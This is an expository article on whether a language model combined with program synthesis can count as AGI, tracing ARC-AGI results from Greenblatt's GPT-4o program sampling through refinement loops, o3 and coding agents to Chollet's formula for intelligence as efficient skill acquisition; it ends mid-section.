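# Whether a language model combined with program synthesis can count as AGI, and how to define AGI so that the claim can be tested

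## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose ability is general, rather than limited to one task such as playing chess or filtering spam. The phrase came into use in about 2002, when a group of researchers preparing a book on machines with the full range of human intelligence adopted it at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. They felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to mean almost anything. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, but nobody had noticed, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The name caught on, but there is still no agreed account of what "general" requires.

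In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve about half of a sample of puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test meant to measure progress towards AGI. He did this by having GPT-4o write thousands of short programs per puzzle (*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, 2024). *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that on unpublished puzzles his system scored 43%, while GPT-4o scored 5% when simply asked for the answers.

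It is debatable whether a language model solved the puzzles. One reader called the whole thing a human-AI system, because Greenblatt had done some of the thinking when he wrote the prompts. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, described it as neurosymbolic, meaning that it combined a neural network with a symbolic system, here the interpreter that ran the programs. Greenblatt, replying to comments on the Redwood Research blog, said that he and GPT-4o shared the credit.

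The score is no longer remarkable, since by November 2026 the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each scored 98.5% on the same version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The design has spread. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the defining theme of 2025 as the "refinement loop", which repeatedly revises a program for each task. The larger claim has also grown bolder. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

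### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Because much of that text is code and argument, the model can also write programs and reason in words. In ordinary use, its internal settings stay fixed after training, and it gets all information specific to a new problem from the prompt, which is the text or images that a user supplies.

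Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, which here is usually a handful of input-output examples. If the only example turns 3 into 9, both "multiply by three" and "square it" fit. If a second example turns 5 into 25, only "square it" fits both. The verifier is the component that runs each candidate program and compares its output with the known examples. It is separate from the language model, which cannot change its results. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so a blind search soon runs out of time. A language model can help by proposing plausible programs. In a hybrid system, the model proposes programs and a search process runs them, checks them, and selects or revises them.

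Any model also runs inside a harness, sometimes called a scaffold, which is the software that gives it memory, tools, prompts and rules for trying again. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a later version of ARC-AGI with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model wrote, and 99.9% with a different harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

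A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its makers usually withhold some tasks as a held-out test set, because a developer who has seen the tasks can fit a system to them. ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are public and 100 are fully private. The other 100 are "semi-private", meaning that the organisers have not published them but do send them to commercial models over the internet, at some risk of a leak.

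### One puzzle, and why memory should not help

Each ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few worked examples, typically three, and a test. Each example is a pair of grids, at most 30 cells by 30, with every cell in one of ten colours. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the result cell by cell, and gets two attempts.

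In one puzzle from the public evaluation set, the input is a large grid filled with a symmetrical pattern, part of which is hidden by a light-blue rectangle. The output is the missing piece. Most people's first idea, mirroring the matching area on the other side of the pattern, works on the examples but not on the test grid, where the rectangle's mirror image falls partly off the edge. Readers of Greenblatt's post argued about whether the puzzle was broken until one of them showed how to recover the remaining cells from the pattern's other symmetries. Another reader had looked at it for three minutes without making progress. So some of these puzzles are not easy for people, although two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

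Chollet explained the design in a June 2024 interview, Patel's *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. In his view, a language model stores a vast number of patterns and small solution programs, and it solves a familiar kind of problem by fetching the right program and filling in the values. ARC is meant to consist of tasks for which the model has no stored program. People wrote the tasks by hand, each with its own logic, and the tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the understanding of objects, counting and simple geometry that a four-year-old already has. Training on the whole internet should therefore give a model no advantage.

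Early results fit this account. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when prompted directly. In the first ARC competition, also held in 2020, a brute-force program search won with about 20%, and no deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

Errors in reading the grids and prior training on similar puzzles both complicate this. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o could not reliably identify the colours of cells in images larger than 12 by 12, and much of his effort went into describing the grids to it in text. Some failures that looked like an inability to reason were therefore probably failures to read the grid, contrary to Chollet's view that language models read the grids perfectly well and fail only because each task is unfamiliar. How novel a task is also depends on what a system has trained on. The public puzzles are on the internet, so a model may well have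 trained on them, and Chollet himself allowed that a developer could raise the score through memorisation by training on millions of similar puzzles. Memorisation does not seem to have raised Greenblatt's score much, since Chollet and colleagues measured almost the same score on the public tasks, 42%, as on the semi-private ones.

### Three questions that people run together

In that interview, Patel asked whether a score of 80% within a year would mean that language models were on track to AGI. This question combines several others.

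The question of whether a system of this design could be AGI covers a whole family of systems, most of which nobody has built, so the failure of one is little evidence about the rest. On this question, the two sides of the 2024 dispute were closer than they sounded. Chollet thought that language models alone would not reach AGI, but he recommended a hybrid in which deep learning guides an outer program search. Greenblatt thought it plausible that much larger language models, given tools and scaffolding, could become AGI in the sense of AI that massively speeds up research and development.

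To decide whether a system is AGI, one first has to say what the system includes. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. An unreleased model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society observes that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems achieve together. The 2024 result also needs this clarification, because "the system" might mean GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o plus the software that ran and sorted its programs, or all of that plus Greenblatt, who spent about six days on the prompts and other work.

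There is a surprising amount of agreement that a given score does not show that a system is AGI. Greenblatt told a commenter that solving ARC-AGI by a method tuned to it would not indicate general intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, reported Astra's 99.9% as a major milestone and said in the same post that it was not claiming the model was AGI. But the score doesn't show that the system isn't AGI either, so that question remains open.

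### What makes a claim testable

A claim is testable when its proponents and skeptics can agree in advance on an observation that would count against it. The observation need not refute the claim conclusively, but it must be something that could happen and that both sides would recognise if it did.

When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he answered that the word was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to 虎嗅网. His claim is therefore not testable, since it is hard to think of a result that would disprove it.

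Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on the third version of the benchmark, made a better claim. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes him as saying that beating it would not mean we have AGI, but that as long as it stood unsolved one could be very confident that we don't. A sceptic can therefore cite the benchmark as evidence against a system being AGI, but only until the system passes it. By Donkers's own rule, passing would not be evidence that the system is AGI.

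Agreeing beforehand on what would settle the question is difficult. In the comments under the Redwood post, one sceptic said that two things would change their mind: a search through fewer than 500 programs per puzzle, and results on the private puzzles that were competitive with people's. Greenblatt replied with a score of 36% from about 256 programs and asked whether that made a difference. The sceptic said it barely did, and asked for a feedback loop in which the model would improve its own programs. The feedback loop was a new condition, but only the first of the original two had clearly been met, since Greenblatt's own guess for typical online workers was around 70%. Nobody had said beforehand how much meeting only one condition should change the sceptic's mind.

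Vague terms weaken a claim as much as vague thresholds do. Another commenter defended the claim that ARC requires neurosymbolic methods by saying what would falsify it: a high score from a language model that takes the puzzle as a prompt and returns the answer. That makes the claim properly testable, but Greenblatt complained that it has little interesting content if every use of a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic.

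In the original post, he gave probabilities for several predictions, including an 80% chance that the next generation of models able to handle images as well as text would substantially advance the ARC score. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 that December, he reviewed the predictions and judged that he had been, if anything, slightly underconfident. He still had to decide whether o3 counted as "next generation", but this was a minor question because there is little room to dispute a percentage score on a known set of puzzles. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have tried to do something similar for generality. They listed ten very different tasks and said in advance that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of it.

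### The word decides the verdict

Assuming everyone agrees on the facts about Greenblatt's 2024 system, we can test it against three meanings of AGI now in use, and then against the view that the word names no single property.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The system does not meet this definition. It learned new rules from about three examples each, which is the kind of ability the definition describes, but it needed thousands of attempts to do so and worked on a single puzzle format that a person had prepared it for.

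AGI can also mean broad competence. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because there was no fixed limit to what people could ask of them. By that standard, GPT-4o already qualifies on its own, and adding Greenblatt's program search makes no difference. People who require breadth at a human level of skill would probably not count the combination as AGI.

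The third meaning is economic. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Completing coloured grids falls far short of that standard. A system that met it would count as AGI whether or not it used program search.

Hanna and Bender think that "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit whoever is trying to build it. If they are right and the term names no single property, then the question of whether Greenblatt's system was AGI has no answer, and it is more useful to ask what the system could do and at what cost.

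Hu Zhe argues in 虎嗅网 that the dispute over Astra is itself evidence that AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would have stopped if Astra had really crossed the threshold. This does not follow, because people who mean different things by "AGI" would keep disagreeing about any system, even one whose every score they accepted.

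## How a language model and program search work together

Greenblatt's 2024 system is now mostly of historical interest, but it is the easiest to learn from because it is simple and he published nearly every detail. Later systems also propose programs and check them, but they differ in what they treat as a program, what checks it, and how much of the procedure a person fixes in advance.

### Greenblatt's method step by step

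The system first gave GPT-4o the puzzle as images and text. Greenblatt added the text because the model misread the colours in larger images, and *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* lists several descriptions of each grid. One gave every cell's colour with a spreadsheet-style coordinate such as A7. Another listed the coordinates of each colour, grouped into connected shapes. A third moved every shape to the top left corner, so that identical shapes had the same description wherever they were in the grid. If the input and output grids were the same size, the prompt could also list the cells that had changed, for example from black to green.

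The prompt also contained several solved puzzles, with reasoning Greenblatt had written by hand that led from the grids to the rule and then to the code. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt because the model gets a few demonstrations and no extra training. Including images, the prompt was about 30,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. Greenblatt made one version for puzzles in which the grid changes size and another for the rest. He later suspected that he had been more meticulous than necessary, since GPT-4o did not follow his demonstrations very closely.

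GPT-4o then reasoned about the rule in words and wrote a Python function to apply it, repeating this about 5,000 times per puzzle. The attempts differed because a language model picks each token partly at random. The verifier tested each function on the examples.

The system then revised failed programs for any puzzle that had fewer than 32 programs fitting all the examples. It picked the twelve whose outputs were closest to correct, measured by the number of wrong cells, with a small penalty for similarity to one another. It showed GPT-4o each program with its actual and correct outputs and asked for a corrected version. It did this about 3,000 times per puzzle, with 384 attempts for the closest program, 288 for the next, and fewer for each one after that.

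Finally, the system took every program that fitted all the examples and ran it on the test grid. It discarded any output identical to the test input, since no ARC puzzle leaves the grid unchanged, and used the three most common remaining outputs as its guesses. Discarding unchanged grids mattered because a program that does nothing often gets most of the cells right.

Greenblatt's method solved 50% of 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set (with a standard error of 5 percentage points), or 48% with the two guesses that the competition allowed. On easier public training puzzles that he had set aside while developing the method, it scored 72%, compared with 85% for online workers. The 43% score on the semi-private puzzles came from a smaller run with 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

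Greenblatt's method scored 50% on the public set, about level with the 52% of the best earlier system. These were the only puzzles that both had tried. He first presented his result as a record because he compared it with the earlier system's 34% on the private set. When commenters pointed out the 52%, he agreed and wrote that he would not have claimed a record if he had known. The earlier system may have been overfitted to the public puzzles, but Greenblatt's used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as previous work.

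### Why more samples help, and how much

If each program GPT-4o writes for a given puzzle has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, then the probability that *k* programs are all wrong is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one is right is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 0.001, the model is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 on average. With 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one is right is 63.2% rather than 100%, because some batches of 1,000 contain several right programs and others contain none. With 8,000 programs, the chance is 99.97%, so the model will almost always produce at least one right program.

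The same calculation for harder and easier puzzles looks like this:

| Chance that one program is right | *k* = 1 | *k* = 125 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 8,000 | *k* = 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 71.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 11.8% | 63.2% | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 55.1% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 47.3% |
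| Average of the four puzzles | 0.3% | 21.2% | 43.4% | 65.7% | 86.8% |

Each puzzle goes from almost never solved to almost always solved within a fairly narrow range of *k*, but the average in the bottom row climbs steadily. From 125 programs onwards, each eightfold increase in *k* adds 21 or 22 points, so accuracy rises with the logarithm of *k*. The system solves most puzzles whose *p* is well above 1/*k* and few whose *p* is well below it, and each doubling of *k* halves that cut-off. If the values of *p* are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the table, each doubling adds roughly the same number of solved puzzles. Greenblatt found that each doubling added about 3 points, a slower rise than in the table, as one would expect if his puzzles covered a wider range of difficulty.

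The even spread is a simplification. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On each problem, the failure rate falls exponentially as the number of attempts increases, which they confirmed on each of the 128 mathematics problems they checked. The average over many problems improves much more slowly if enough of them have a very small *p*, because those problems remain unsolved even after many attempts. A straight line on a logarithmic scale can't continue forever, since it would eventually pass 100%.

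More samples don't help if *p* is practically zero. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of models. Google's small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none, perhaps because their training had included less code.

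When *p* is small, the formula is very nearly 1 − e^(−*kp*), so doubling each program's chance of being right helps about as much as doubling the number of programs. Greenblatt spent most of his six days raising *p*. He estimated that his first prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs per puzzle to reach 37%, but a mixture of his prompts reached it with about 5,000. Starting from a nearly correct program with its mistakes marked is evidently much better than starting from the puzzle alone. Revision raised the score from 37% to 50% with about 3,000 more programs, whereas reaching 50% with only new programs from his best prompt would have taken about 100,000 in total.

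Even so, Greenblatt estimated that the method would need about 2 million programs per puzzle to reach 70%, his guess for typical online workers on these puzzles. The estimate assumes that revision would keep helping at the same rate, which he called dubious. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark by brute force, with no language model, would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

### Programs that fit every example and are still wrong

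The formula gives the chance that at least one of the generated programs is right. The system still has to find that program, and it can observe only which programs fit the examples. Brown and colleagues call the chance of generating a right answer coverage and the ability to identify it precision, and they show that the two can differ widely. On a set of mathematics word problems, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But there was no automatic check on the answers, and the usual ways of choosing one, such as a majority vote, missed nearly all the extra right answers, with the best method improving only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

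The examples in an ARC puzzle provide only a weak check on a program. Suppose that in every example the input grid is five cells wide with a blue cell at the left edge, and the output extends this cell into a line across the grid. One program colours cells blue until it reaches the right edge. Another copies the blue cell four times to the right. Both fit all the examples, but if the test grid is eight cells wide, the second program stops three cells short.

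A program can fit every example and still fail on the test grid. *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) reports programs that repeat a move a fixed number of times and would therefore fall short on a longer grid. It also describes a program that handled examples with horizontal lines but would have failed on a test with vertical ones. The extreme case, which *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) mentions, is a program that contains the example answers and returns them, so it passes every check but has no answer for the test grid.

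*MADIL* (2025) presents a program search for ARC that favours short descriptions. When the search found a program that fitted all of a puzzle's examples, that program was also right on the test 82% of the time. Programs written by a language model may do better or worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that on coding problems, weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones. A weak model with many attempts is therefore not quite equivalent to a strong model with few, even if both end up with programs that pass the basic tests.

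In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a language model proposes programs, and separate examples are used to choose among them. The model therefore only has to give good programs a reasonable chance of appearing, and its judgement doesn't have to be trusted. The error that choosing this way can introduce grows roughly with √(log *k* / *m*), where *k* is the number of programs proposed and *m* is the number of examples kept aside for checking. Leaving out constants, this is about 0.2 for 8,000 programs and 200 examples. With only three examples it is about 1.7, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

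ARC programs generalise much better than that, so something other than the check must be helping. This is probably partly because language models tend to write the kind of program a person would write, and people designed the puzzles. Greenblatt's vote also helps, as long as the right programs agree on the test grid and the wrong ones go wrong in different ways. The vote can fail when one wrong idea is very common, as the mirror rule was among human readers of the puzzle with the hidden rectangle.

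### Evolving programs

Greenblatt's system revised its programs only once. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (Jeremy Berman, December 2024) describes a system that revised its programs over several generations and scored 53.6%, against Greenblatt's 43%. Berman's system used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% on the semi-private puzzles when ARC Prize asked it directly for the answers.

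Berman's system ranked Python functions first by how many example grids they reproduced perfectly, and then by how many cells they got right. The best functions became "parents". The system gave the model each parent and its mistakes, and the model wrote a batch of new functions, the best of which became the next parents. This continued until a function fitted every example or the system reached its limit on generations. The system wrote at most 500 functions per puzzle, about a quarter of the number in Greenblatt's 43% run.

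Choosing only the best functions as parents can discard a useful one. Berman describes a case where thirty functions solve the first two examples and a single function solves the third. If the ten best become parents, the only function that solves the third example is lost. He therefore also ran a second track that put several parents in one prompt, including, for each example, at least one that had solved it. These longer prompts cost more, and the model attended less to each part of them, so he kept both tracks.

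It is less clear how much the generations themselves contributed. On 60 training puzzles, Berman found that one generation of 200 functions solved 42 and four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be luck. He also points out that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, but some of these would have turned up anyway if he had sampled more functions in the first. His better evidence comes from several puzzles that only the four-generation version solved. On these, the single generation had produced many functions whose output was wrong in just one or two cells.

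Berman's procedure is a refinement loop, a pattern that Chollet and colleagues saw throughout 2025. They also use the term for loops that improve a model rather than a program. E. Pang's system evolved Python programs, as Berman's did, and also built a library of reusable pieces. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, trained the language model on the records of its own searches. In test-time training, the system adjusts the network's internal settings using the examples from the puzzle it is trying to solve. A refinement loop doesn't need a language model. CompressARC, for example, is a tiny network with no previous training that learns from one puzzle at a time and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

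Berman gave up Python the following year because the rules in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, were often too complicated to express neatly in code (*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, 2025). His new system evolved instructions in plain English, written by xAI's model Grok-4. Other copies of Grok-4 followed the instructions on the example grids, and the system scored the results against the known outputs. With at most 40 sets of instructions per puzzle, it reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a record at the time.

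English instructions make the check less reliable. An interpreter does the same thing every time it runs a program, but a language model may apply a good instruction incorrectly or produce the right grid despite a bad one. Comparing its output with the known output still catches many of these errors on the examples, but the test grid has no known output.

### o3 and programs written in words

In December 2024, two weeks after Berman's first result, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. No outside programmer had built a search for it. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps in words, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

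In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet thought that o3, unlike earlier language models, could combine its stored programs into a new one when a task required one. He said he was speculating about how o3 worked, but that it appeared to search through possible chains of thought, each in effect a program in natural language, and that some kind of evaluator model presumably guided the search. He compared this to the tree search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program.

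Chollet also explained how o3 differed from the program search he had been recommending. No interpreter can run a chain of thought, so another model has to evaluate it, and this evaluation may fail on unfamiliar problems, which matter most here. He thought that o3 also depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero could learn a game by playing against itself.

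ARC Prize's figures suggest a more ordinary explanation than his for why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. He argued that the search had to explore an enormous number of paths. In the expensive run, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per puzzle and used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 per sample. The cheaper run, with six samples per puzzle, also used about 56,000 tokens per sample. So the total was huge mainly because OpenAI ran the model on each puzzle 1,024 times, much as Greenblatt had done with GPT-4o. Token counts can't show whether a chain of 56,000 tokens contains a real search, with wrong turns and backtracking, or is just a long train of thought.

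At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the cheap run cost $26 per puzzle and the expensive one cost $4,560, while a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

Chollet and colleagues still held this view in 2026. They write that one can interpret a chain of thought as a natural-language program that turns one internal state into another, and that longer chains leave more room for exploring and verifying. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version used 138,000 on the same puzzle. They also quote passages in which models notice that a rule fails and look for another, which shows that models do revise their ideas in words. But if every chain of thought is a program, then every reasoning model does program synthesis by definition, so saying that a particular model does it tells us little about how that model works.

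### Agents that write and test their own files

In Greenblatt's and Berman's systems, a person decided in advance how many programs to write, when to revise them and how to choose which output to submit. A coding agent makes many of these decisions itself. It is a language model in a harness that lets it create files, run commands and read the results, and it continues until it determines that the task is finished.

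*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. It runs an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. For ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the original puzzles but more complex rules, several agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A refiner stage then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs, instead of counting votes as Greenblatt's system did.

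ARC-AGI-3 needs a different approach because it consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goals. Frieder's agents try a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. They keep files of the rules they have confirmed or ruled out, along with scripts that might be useful again. These files remain when the model's context (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) fills up and has to be restarted. The system does not train the model on the test games, so the agents learn about each game only through the context and these files.

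Games also let an agent gather new evidence for checking its rules. A static puzzle has a fixed set of about three examples, while every move in a game produces a new observation. An agent that can't decide between two rules can therefore look for a move where the rules predict different results. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) writes a Python program that simulates the game, checks the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan. According to the paper, the agent could build useful simulations but was not yet reliable at using them, exploring or comparing alternatives.

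In the ARC-AGI-2 competition, the system has to run without internet access on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and finish within 12 hours. There are 240 hidden puzzles with about 340 test grids between them. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that a smaller Qwen model can generate around 62,000 tokens per grid in the time available, not much more than one of o3's 1,024 samples. Frieder's model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its internal settings. At the common precision of 16 bits each, these would take up about 350 gigabytes, but the four cards have only 96 in total. Frieder therefore removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per number, with further training to limit the damage.

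The best submissions on the competition's public leaderboards scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, the latter on a single larger card in nine hours. Despite its name, the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 uses semi-private puzzles, while the final ranking uses private ones. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. Frieder credits many choices in design, training and how the model was run, rather than any single component.

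### Where the language model ends and the hybrid begins

Greenblatt's system divided easily into GPT-4o, which produced text, and the ordinary software he had written around it. Chollet also considered the terminology settled, and said in a post quoted under *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had been neurosymbolic too.

The commenters soon raised cases that were harder to classify. AlphaGo combines neural networks with a search through possible moves, but one of its networks can beat professionals without any search, and it is unclear whether AlphaGo is still neurosymbolic when it plays that way. Commenters also suggested training a language model on sequences that each contain a puzzle, the program that solves it, and the resulting grid. The model could then write out a program as a step in its reasoning and give the answer without running it.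 With more training, it might not need to write the program either. If this worked, the hybrid would have become a plain language model that gave the same answers.

Something like the first half of this is already happening, with the harness shaping the model. SOAR trains its model on searches the model has taken part in. Frieder's system records its agents' sessions so that the model can learn from them, and one of the selected submissions in each competition used settings trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. A model trained in this way has learned when to write a test and what to do if the test fails, which Greenblatt's software handled in 2024.

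Chollet and colleagues expect AI companies to build general refinement loops into their commercial services. Someone who sends such a service a puzzle and receives a grid may then have no way of knowing whether the service ran any code to produce it. This had begun to be a problem in 2024, when ARC Prize wanted to test "pure models" with one standard prompt and no added optimisation. It observed that OpenAI had fixed how much searching o1, the predecessor of o3, would do, and had not told developers the amount.

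Greenblatt had a different objection to the distinction. He wrote that human software engineers are much worse at their jobs without a Python interpreter, yet nobody concludes from this that only neurosymbolic intelligence will work. The comparison fits his own system rather badly, though it fits a coding agent much better. In his system, GPT-4o did not decide when to run a program, and it decided what to do about the result only when the software sent a program back for revision.

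Running a program on a known example can show that the program is wrong, however likely the model rated it to be right. If the model only reasons about what the program would do, nothing outside the model checks it. A full log shows whether the system ran the program. A model trained to use code may write and test a program for a hard puzzle but answer an easy one directly, so "hybrid" describes how the system worked on a particular puzzle and may not apply to the next.

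## The view that general intelligence is efficient learning of new skills

One way to judge a hybrid system is by how much data and expert knowledge it needed to solve its puzzles, rather than by how many it solved. Chollet (2019) developed this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC. He starts from the fact that a developer can make a system skilled at any fixed task. With enough examples, the system can store a good response to nearly every case it will meet. With enough expert knowledge, a programmer can write the responses by hand. In both cases, the higher score mostly reflects the data or the programmer.

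In a later talk with Mike Knoop, the co-founder of ARC Prize, Chollet compared a stock of skills to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company (Knoop and Chollet, 2024, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*). The network connects a fixed set of places, while the company can connect new ones as people need them. Calling a program intelligent because it is skilled confuses the road with the company that built it.

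On this view, intelligence is the rate at which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. An image classifier that recognises a cat in a photograph it has never seen shows what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation. The photograph is new to the classifier, but its developer knew that it would be shown cats. Chollet requires developer-aware generalisation, in which the situation is new to both the system and its developer. Otherwise, the developer could have prepared the system for it, and nobody could tell whether the score was due to the system or the developer.

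He does not think any system is intelligent at everything. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems look alike. Human intelligence is therefore general only over the tasks that matter to humans, and any measure of intelligence has to state which tasks it covers.

### The formula

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. Program synthesis fits this distinction well. In Greenblatt's case, GPT-4o and the software around it were the system, and each Python function was a skill program. A function may solve its puzzle perfectly, but it isn't intelligent in Chollet's sense because it can't learn to do anything else.

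With most of the subscripts removed, and Pr for probability, the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is:

*I* = average over tasks *T* of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ over *C* of ( Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ) ]

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task, and *ω* is a weight the evaluator chooses to reflect how much the task matters. *C* is a curriculum, the series of examples or experiences that the system gets in training. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to *θ*, weighting each by its probability, so a system that learns only from an unlikely series of examples gets little credit.

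The remaining terms rely on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Take the shortest program that performs the task at level *θ*. Each of the three terms is a share of that program's length:

- *P*, for priors, is the share that the system already contains when training on the task begins. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing the capital of France adds nothing to *P* on a grid puzzle.
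- *E*, for experience, is the share that the training examples supply and the system didn't already have. A tenth example that repeats the first nine adds nothing.
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing if one combines the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that fits the training examples.

If the simplest rule that fits the examples also works on the test, *GD* is zero. The puzzle with the hidden rectangle has a higher *GD*, because mirroring the pattern fits every example but fails on the test grid. For this reason, Chollet warned in the same paper that choosing the simplest program that fits the examples would not generalise well on ARC.

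Nobody can calculate *I* for a real system, because the formula uses the length of the shortest program for a task, and no general procedure can find that length. The formula does list the things that a fair test would have to control. Chollet acknowledged that ARC did not measure the generalisation difficulty of its puzzles.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B see the same examples and both reach a skill of 0.8. There is only one curriculum, and *ω* is 1. A's developers built in 600 of the 1,000 bits, while B started with 200. The examples give each system another 200 bits, and the simplest program that fits the examples contains those same 200. A is then missing 200 bits and B is missing 600.

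| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, *θ* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Priors, *P* | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generalisation difficulty, *GD* | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *θ* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A and B would tie on a leaderboard, but by the formula B is six times as intelligent. A's extra priors double the denominator and also divide the numerator by three, because A had less left to work out. In the extreme case, a system that contains the entire solution has a *GD* of zero, so it gets no credit however well it performs.

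For a language model, *P* would include everything in its training that bears on the puzzle, such as Python, other grid puzzles and perhaps ARC's own public tasks. Greenblatt's hand-written demonstrations would count too. People also bring prior knowledge to a new task. Patel pointed out to Chollet that nobody learns mathematics from the axioms and that children need years of drills, and Chollet agreed that reasoning needs building blocks. The formula includes both a person's schooling and a model's pretraining in *P*, so the comparison is fair in principle, but nobody knows how to measure either.

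ARC was supposed to make the number unnecessary. If the puzzles require only core knowledge, which every adult has, then people and machines start with the same relevant knowledge and one can compare their scores directly. This works for a system that brings only core knowledge, but not for one that has practised on a very large number of similar puzzles.

### Compute is not in the formula

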